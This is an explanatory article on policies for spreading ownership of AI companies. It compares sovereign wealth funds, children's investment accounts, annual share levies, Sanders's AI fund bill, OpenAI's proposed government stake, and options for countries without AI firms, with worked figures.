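On Patel's podcast, Trammell suggested that the government could use a broad tax to buy shares in a company like Anthropic and give them to everyone. He thought this was better than seizing shares from "some particular company that everyone happens to know about". They discussed a tax on spending, like Europe's value-added tax, as one such broad tax. In their essay, Trammell and Patel explain that a flat tax on spending need not discourage saving, because it takes the same fraction whenever people spend the money.

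Buying 1% of every listed American company would have cost $695 billion at the end of 2025. American consumers spend about $21 trillion a year, so a 3.3% tax on that spending would have paid for the purchase. Divided equally, the shares would have been worth about $2,000 a person. Someone who spends half the national average would have paid about $1,000 in tax and received twice that in shares.

Imas thinks owning shares has an advantage over receiving a monthly cheque. People who can no longer earn a wage would depend on whichever politicians controlled the cheque, whereas shareholders have property rights. But he doesn't know which companies the government should buy shares in. Patel gave the example of Anthropic becoming worthless while an unexpected robotics company takes over.

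The government can avoid choosing among listed companies by buying shares in all of them, as an index fund does. To buy shares in private companies, it would still need a list of companies, fair prices and the owners' consent to sell. Imas also warned that capital takes years to pay off. At a 7% return, $2,000 of shares earns $140 a year, which is little help to someone who has just lost a job.

People who own shares outright can sell them. Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies in 1992, and many sold theirs for a few dollars to buyers who went on to control the companies. Trammell and Patel suggest that it might be necessary to limit how fast people may spend their capital. A government can prevent such sales by keeping the shares in one fund, but then politicians decide what the fund pays out.

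### Norway and Alaska

Norway's state fund, which invests the country's oil and gas income abroad, was worth about $2 trillion at the end of 2025, or more than $350,000 for each Norwegian. It owns about 1.5% of the world's listed shares. Norwegians have no individual accounts in the fund, and the government spends roughly 3% of its value each year through the ordinary budget.

Norway's fund may buy shares in an unlisted company only if the company's board has said it intends to list. In 2012 the fund bought into Formula One on this basis, and the owners then postponed the IPO. In 2023 Norway's central bank, which manages the fund, asked for wider permission to buy unlisted shares. The government refused in 2024, partly because private investments cost more and are less transparent.

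That caution has cost Norway little so far. If the fund had owned 1.5% of Anthropic at the IPO price, the stake would have been worth about $22 billion, or 1% of the fund.

The Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil income, is much smaller, at a little over $80 billion, but it keeps roughly a sixth of its money in private equity. It helped finance Juno Therapeutics, a cancer-drug company founded in 2013, more than a year before Juno listed. Singapore's and Qatar's state funds both bought Anthropic shares before its IPO. Large public funds can evidently get into private deals that are closed to small savers, but they have to choose their deals, so citizens depend on the managers' judgement.

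Alaska also pays each resident a yearly dividend. The *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, a 2026 U.S. Senate bill that cites Alaska as a precedent, lists payments of $3,284 in 2022, $1,312 in 2023, $1,702 in 2024 and $1,000 in 2025. The 2022 figure included one-off help with energy bills. Most of the variation comes from politics rather than investment results. In 2016 the governor vetoed about half of the dividend to help close a budget gap, and legislators have argued over the amount almost every year since. Imas's fear of depending on politicians therefore applies to a public fund as well as to a cheque.

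### An account for every child

In July 2025 Congress created investment accounts for children, known as Trump Accounts. The government deposits $1,000 for each American child born from 2025 to 2028, and families and others can add up to $5,000 a year. Until the child turns 18, the money must stay in a fund that tracks the S&P 500 or another broad index of mainly American shares and charges no more than 0.1% a year.

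At 7% a year after inflation, a $1,000 deposit grows to about $3,400 in 18 years. A child whose parents add $5,000 every year would have about $173,000, or 51 times as much. The deposit gives every eligible child some stock, but the accounts as a whole could widen the gap between rich and poor children.

The accounts also can't hold shares in private companies. eWeek's *Washington Wants a Piece of the AI Boom* cites a report that Trump administration officials discussed putting AI companies' shares into the accounts. The law allows only index funds, so Congress would probably have to change it first.

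The program is also small. About 3.6 million children are born each year, so the deposits buy about 0.005% of the listed market annually. Buying the public a tenth of American business this way would cost the government trillions of dollars, which is one reason some reformers would rather collect shares directly.

### Taking new shares every year

*Census, Not Sample*, Baldo's blog essay responding to Patel's podcast, proposes that every company issue a small percentage of new shares to a public fund each year. The fund would not have to choose companies, because all of them would contribute shares. It also would not need a private company's permission, just as the government doesn't need permission to collect corporate income tax.

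The fund wouldn't need to know what a company is worth either. If a company has 100 million shares, a 1% levy is a million new shares, whether each is worth a cent or $1,000. This avoids the main difficulty of taxing the value of private companies.

If a company issues a fraction *r* of its existing shares to the fund each year, and no other shares, then after *t* years the fund owns

1 − 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*.

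| Yearly levy | After 10 years | After 30 years | After 50 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 22% |
| 1% | 9% | 26% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 63% |

A levy paid in shares covers private companies, but the fund's stake builds up slowly while AI developers grow fast. If Anthropic had paid 1% of its shares a year since 2021, the fund would have owned less than 5% of the company at the IPO, because sales of new shares to investors would have diluted its stake. At the IPO price, 5% was worth about $75 billion, or $220 for each American. That is close to the $200 that a saver with $10,000 in an index fund missed out on from Anthropic, but people with no savings would have received it too.

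#### Sweden's wage-earner funds

Rudolf Meidner, an economist at Sweden's main trade union federation, designed the best-known share levy in 1975. Under his plan, large companies would have kept their cash but issued new shares worth 20% of their yearly profits to funds controlled by the unions. A company earning 10% on its shareholders' capital would have issued about 2% new shares a year, so the funds would have owned half of it after 35 years.

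Business owners saw this as a gradual takeover, and tens of thousands of people marched against it in Stockholm in October 1983. By then the Social Democratic government had weakened the plan. Under the law it passed that December, companies paid a tax in cash, and five regional funds used the money to buy shares, mainly on the stock exchange. Because the funds now bought shares instead of collecting them as a levy, they lost their automatic claim on private companies. A new centre-right government abolished the funds after the 1991 election.

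Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, revived the levy in a 2021 essay, "Moore's Law for Everything". Each year, companies above a certain value would hand over 2.5% of their shares, and landowners would pay 2.5% of their land's value in cash. Every adult would receive money and shares, which Altman estimated would be worth about $13,500 a year within a decade. If nobody sold the shares, the public would own half of each company after about 28 years. Unlike Meidner, Altman wanted individuals to own the shares, which would prevent a single fund from gaining control but let people sell.

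#### What owners and founders would pay

A 1% levy reduces a 7% return to 5.9%, so $10,000 grows to about $56,500 over 30 years instead of $76,100. This costs an index fund saver about as much as a 1% yearly fee, but she also gets a share of the public fund. Because stock ownership is very unequal, almost everyone outside the richest tenth would probably gain more from an equal share of the fund than they lost on their own holdings.

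Founders would lose a little more of their companies. A founder who keeps 33% after selling shares to investors would have about 30% after ten years of the levy. Baldo admits that this would discourage a few founders.

Baldo also maintains that a uniform levy doesn't distort decisions to invest, but admits in the same essay that it raises the cost of capital. These claims are hard to reconcile. Suppose investors want at least 6.5% a year to fund a new data centre that would earn 7%. They would fund it without the levy, but would refuse if the levy took their return below 6.5%. The levy takes no cash, but it makes it harder for the company to raise new money. Patel also worries that the rate would rise gradually, as income tax rates did.

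Companies would try to avoid the levy. They could borrow instead of selling shares, or promise investors a cut of profits under another name. A levy on ordinary shares alone would miss a start-up's other classes of share. The Senate bill would cover more, because it takes the same proportion of every class and counts partners' stakes as shares. It might still miss a loan whose interest rises with profits.

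#### Who votes the public's shares

After 30 years of a 1% levy, the fund would be the largest shareholder in many companies. Baldo wants it to vote little or not at all, and suggests either passing its votes to citizens or legally barring it from voting. If a ban kept 26% of a company's shares from voting, a founder would need just over 37% of all shares to control the company, instead of just over half.

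Senator Bernie Sanders's bill, by contrast, would have a commission of seven vote the public's shares and appoint as many directors as those shares allow. These directors could put workers' welfare, public safety or the environment ahead of profit, and shareholders could not sue them for it. The president would appoint the commissioners from lists drawn up by the leaders of the Senate and the House, with no more than four from one party.

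This would give the public a say over AI that ordinary index fund savers don't have. It would also give politicians influence over the country's most powerful technology. Who chooses the commissioners is therefore very important, and Meidner's plan failed over the same question.

### The American proposals of 2026

Sanders's bill would take half of each large AI company at once and put the shares in a public fund. It covers listed and private companies, including chip makers and data centre owners, with more than $200 million in yearly AI revenue. A company with 100 million shares would issue another 100 million to the fund. Companies with other businesses would have to spin off their AI operations within 90 days, and the U.S. Senate text appears to bar firms like Microsoft from keeping stakes in AI developers.

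*Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Sanders's Senate office, puts the fund's expected size at $7 trillion, or about $20,500 for each American if shared equally. Even if all of it came from listed companies, a saver with $10,000 in an index fund would lose only about $1,000.

The promised payments are less certain. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) reports that Sanders expects about $1,000 a person each year, or $350 billion in total, which matches the bill's limit of 5% of the fund's value. Because the fund would own half of the companies' shares and would not sell them, the companies would have to pay $700 billion a year in dividends to cover this. All the companies in the S&P 500 paid about $630 billion in dividends in 2024. Sanders acknowledged that many AI companies don't yet make a profit.

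A less noticed problem is that the bill would make it very expensive to raise money. Whenever a company issued shares to investors or employees, it would have to give the fund an equal number.

| | Before raising $10 billion | After |
|---|---|---|
| Public fund | $50 billion | $55 billion |
| Existing private owners | $50 billion | $45 billion |
| New investors | | $10 billion |
| Whole company | $100 billion | $110 billion |

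The existing owners lose $5 billion, half of what the company raised. Under this rule, the $30 billion that Anthropic raised in February 2026 would have cost its private owners $15 billion. Developers would have a strong reason to borrow instead, or to build less.

The Center Square quotes analysts who expect the bill to drive AI companies abroad. The bill would still tax a company that moved its headquarters overseas if its old shareholders kept most of the stock, or if its managers and a large part of its business stayed in America. That might keep existing companies from leaving, but it can't stop founders from starting new ones in other countries. The Congressional Research Service's *AI Investments and Potential Government Stakes in Private AI Firms* (2026) says that companies or their shareholders may challenge the law as unconstitutional. Roll Call thought the bill was unlikely to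 pass a Republican Congress.

OpenAI prefers a voluntary approach. Its April 2026 policy paper proposed a public wealth fund that would give every citizen a stake, including people who own no investments. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) describes the paper's ideas as early and exploratory. By July, the company was in early talks about giving the US government a 5% stake in itself, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026).

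If OpenAI is worth $1 trillion, 5% of it is $50 billion, or about $146 for each American. Paying out 5% of that each year would give everyone about $7 a year. Altman has suggested that other AI companies donate shares too, but a fund that relies on donations would cover only the companies that volunteer. A speaker in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* wondered whether the offer was partly meant to win friends in government or secure contracts.

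President Trump said in June that AI companies could give "pieces" to the American public, but the Congressional Research Service found that his administration had published no details as of July. Axios' *Trump the dealmaker wants a slice of the AI boom* (2026) points out that a 2% stake in a $3 trillion company would be worth $60 billion, which gives the government a financial reason to help that company grow. The government also has to decide whether the company's models are safe to release. A levy on all companies would create less of a conflict of interest, because the public would gain little from favouring one developer over its competitors.

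Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has also mentioned "universal capital accounts", alongside a basic income funded by taxes on AI companies or capital gains. He presents these as responses to a large and permanent fall in the demand for labour, whereas OpenAI's fund and Sanders's bill would take effect whether or not that happens.

### Changing what banks and private companies may do

Trammell and Patel also suggest letting some banks invest savers' deposits more freely, even if the government has to insure those deposits more heavily. American banks hold roughly $19 trillion in deposits, so investing 1% of that in private companies would amount to about $190 billion.

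But little of the profit would reach the depositors. Suppose a bank has $90 of deposits and $10 of its own shareholders' money, and puts $20 into start-ups. If the start-ups triple in value, the bank's shareholders gain $40 and the depositors get their usual interest. If the start-ups lose 60%, the shareholders lose their $10 and the deposit insurer covers the other $2. Competition between banks might push some of the profit into higher interest rates, but savers would do better in an account that openly shared gains and losses.

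Congress tried something similar in 1982, when it let savings and loan associations, which mainly made home loans, put insured deposits into riskier investments. Hundreds of them failed, and the clean-up cost taxpayers about $124 billion.

A higher tax on private companies looks more promising. If private companies paid a yearly tax of 2% of their shares and listed companies paid 1%, a private company worth $500 billion would give up $5 billion more in shares each year than if it were listed. One worth $50 million would give up $500,000 more, which may be less than the yearly cost of being listed. The large private companies that index investors most want to own would therefore have the strongest incentive to list.

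Trammell and Patel cite an extreme version from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in which governments merge the world's leading AI projects into a few giant listed companies and regulate them like utilities. On the podcast, Trammell said that a lead over competitors might let a developer slow down for safety, without making a few people fantastically rich if the public owned the company widely. But even if the public shared the profits, a merger on that scale would concentrate power over AI.

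### Countries with no AI companies

A share levy covers only the companies of the country that imposes it. Brazil could take 1% of every Brazilian company each year and still own no part of OpenAI. Baldo suggests that if the United States had a levy, foreigners could buy into the American fund and through it own part of private American companies, but that would depend on American politics.

Such countries can still buy shares abroad. Norway has no leading AI developer, yet it owns part of nearly every large listed company that makes or uses AI. Its advantage is the savings in its fund, which are worth about four times its yearly output. Nigeria started its fund in 2012 with $1 billion, or about $6 a person. A country that invests 1% of today's output every year for 30 years and earns 7% a year would end up with a fund worth 94% of today's output.

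Trammell and Patel think poor countries will find it harder to catch up once machines can do most work. Poor countries have grown quickly by importing equipment and methods that make their workers more productive. If production no longer needs workers, each country's income will depend mainly on how much capital it already has. Natural resources would help less than expected, since they earn only about 5% of world income and foreigners own much of the resources in poor countries.

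Trammell therefore advised these countries to start buying shares soon, through a state fund or by subsidizing citizens who buy them. If automation makes capital far more productive, even small holdings could pay for a lot. At a 30% annual return, Patel's example, $100 becomes almost $1,400 in ten years. Trammell would prioritize this over retraining workers, though he would do both in case AI advances slowly. Patel doubted that countries with weak schools could become good at retraining. Imas countered that Nigerians use mobile banking more than Germans do.

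Patel also objected that owning the S&P 500 isn't enough for Nigeria if private companies take most of the gains. Imas replied that this depends on whether freely available models stay close behind the best ones. If they do, the gains will spread as they did with electricity, and a broad index will be enough.

A government could also back local start-ups. Britain launched a £500 million fund for its own AI companies in 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service. That is about £7 a person, and it concentrates the risk in one country's start-ups. A government that mainly wants its citizens to share in AI's gains would be safer starting with a cheap global index fund. A large state fund could add private companies later.
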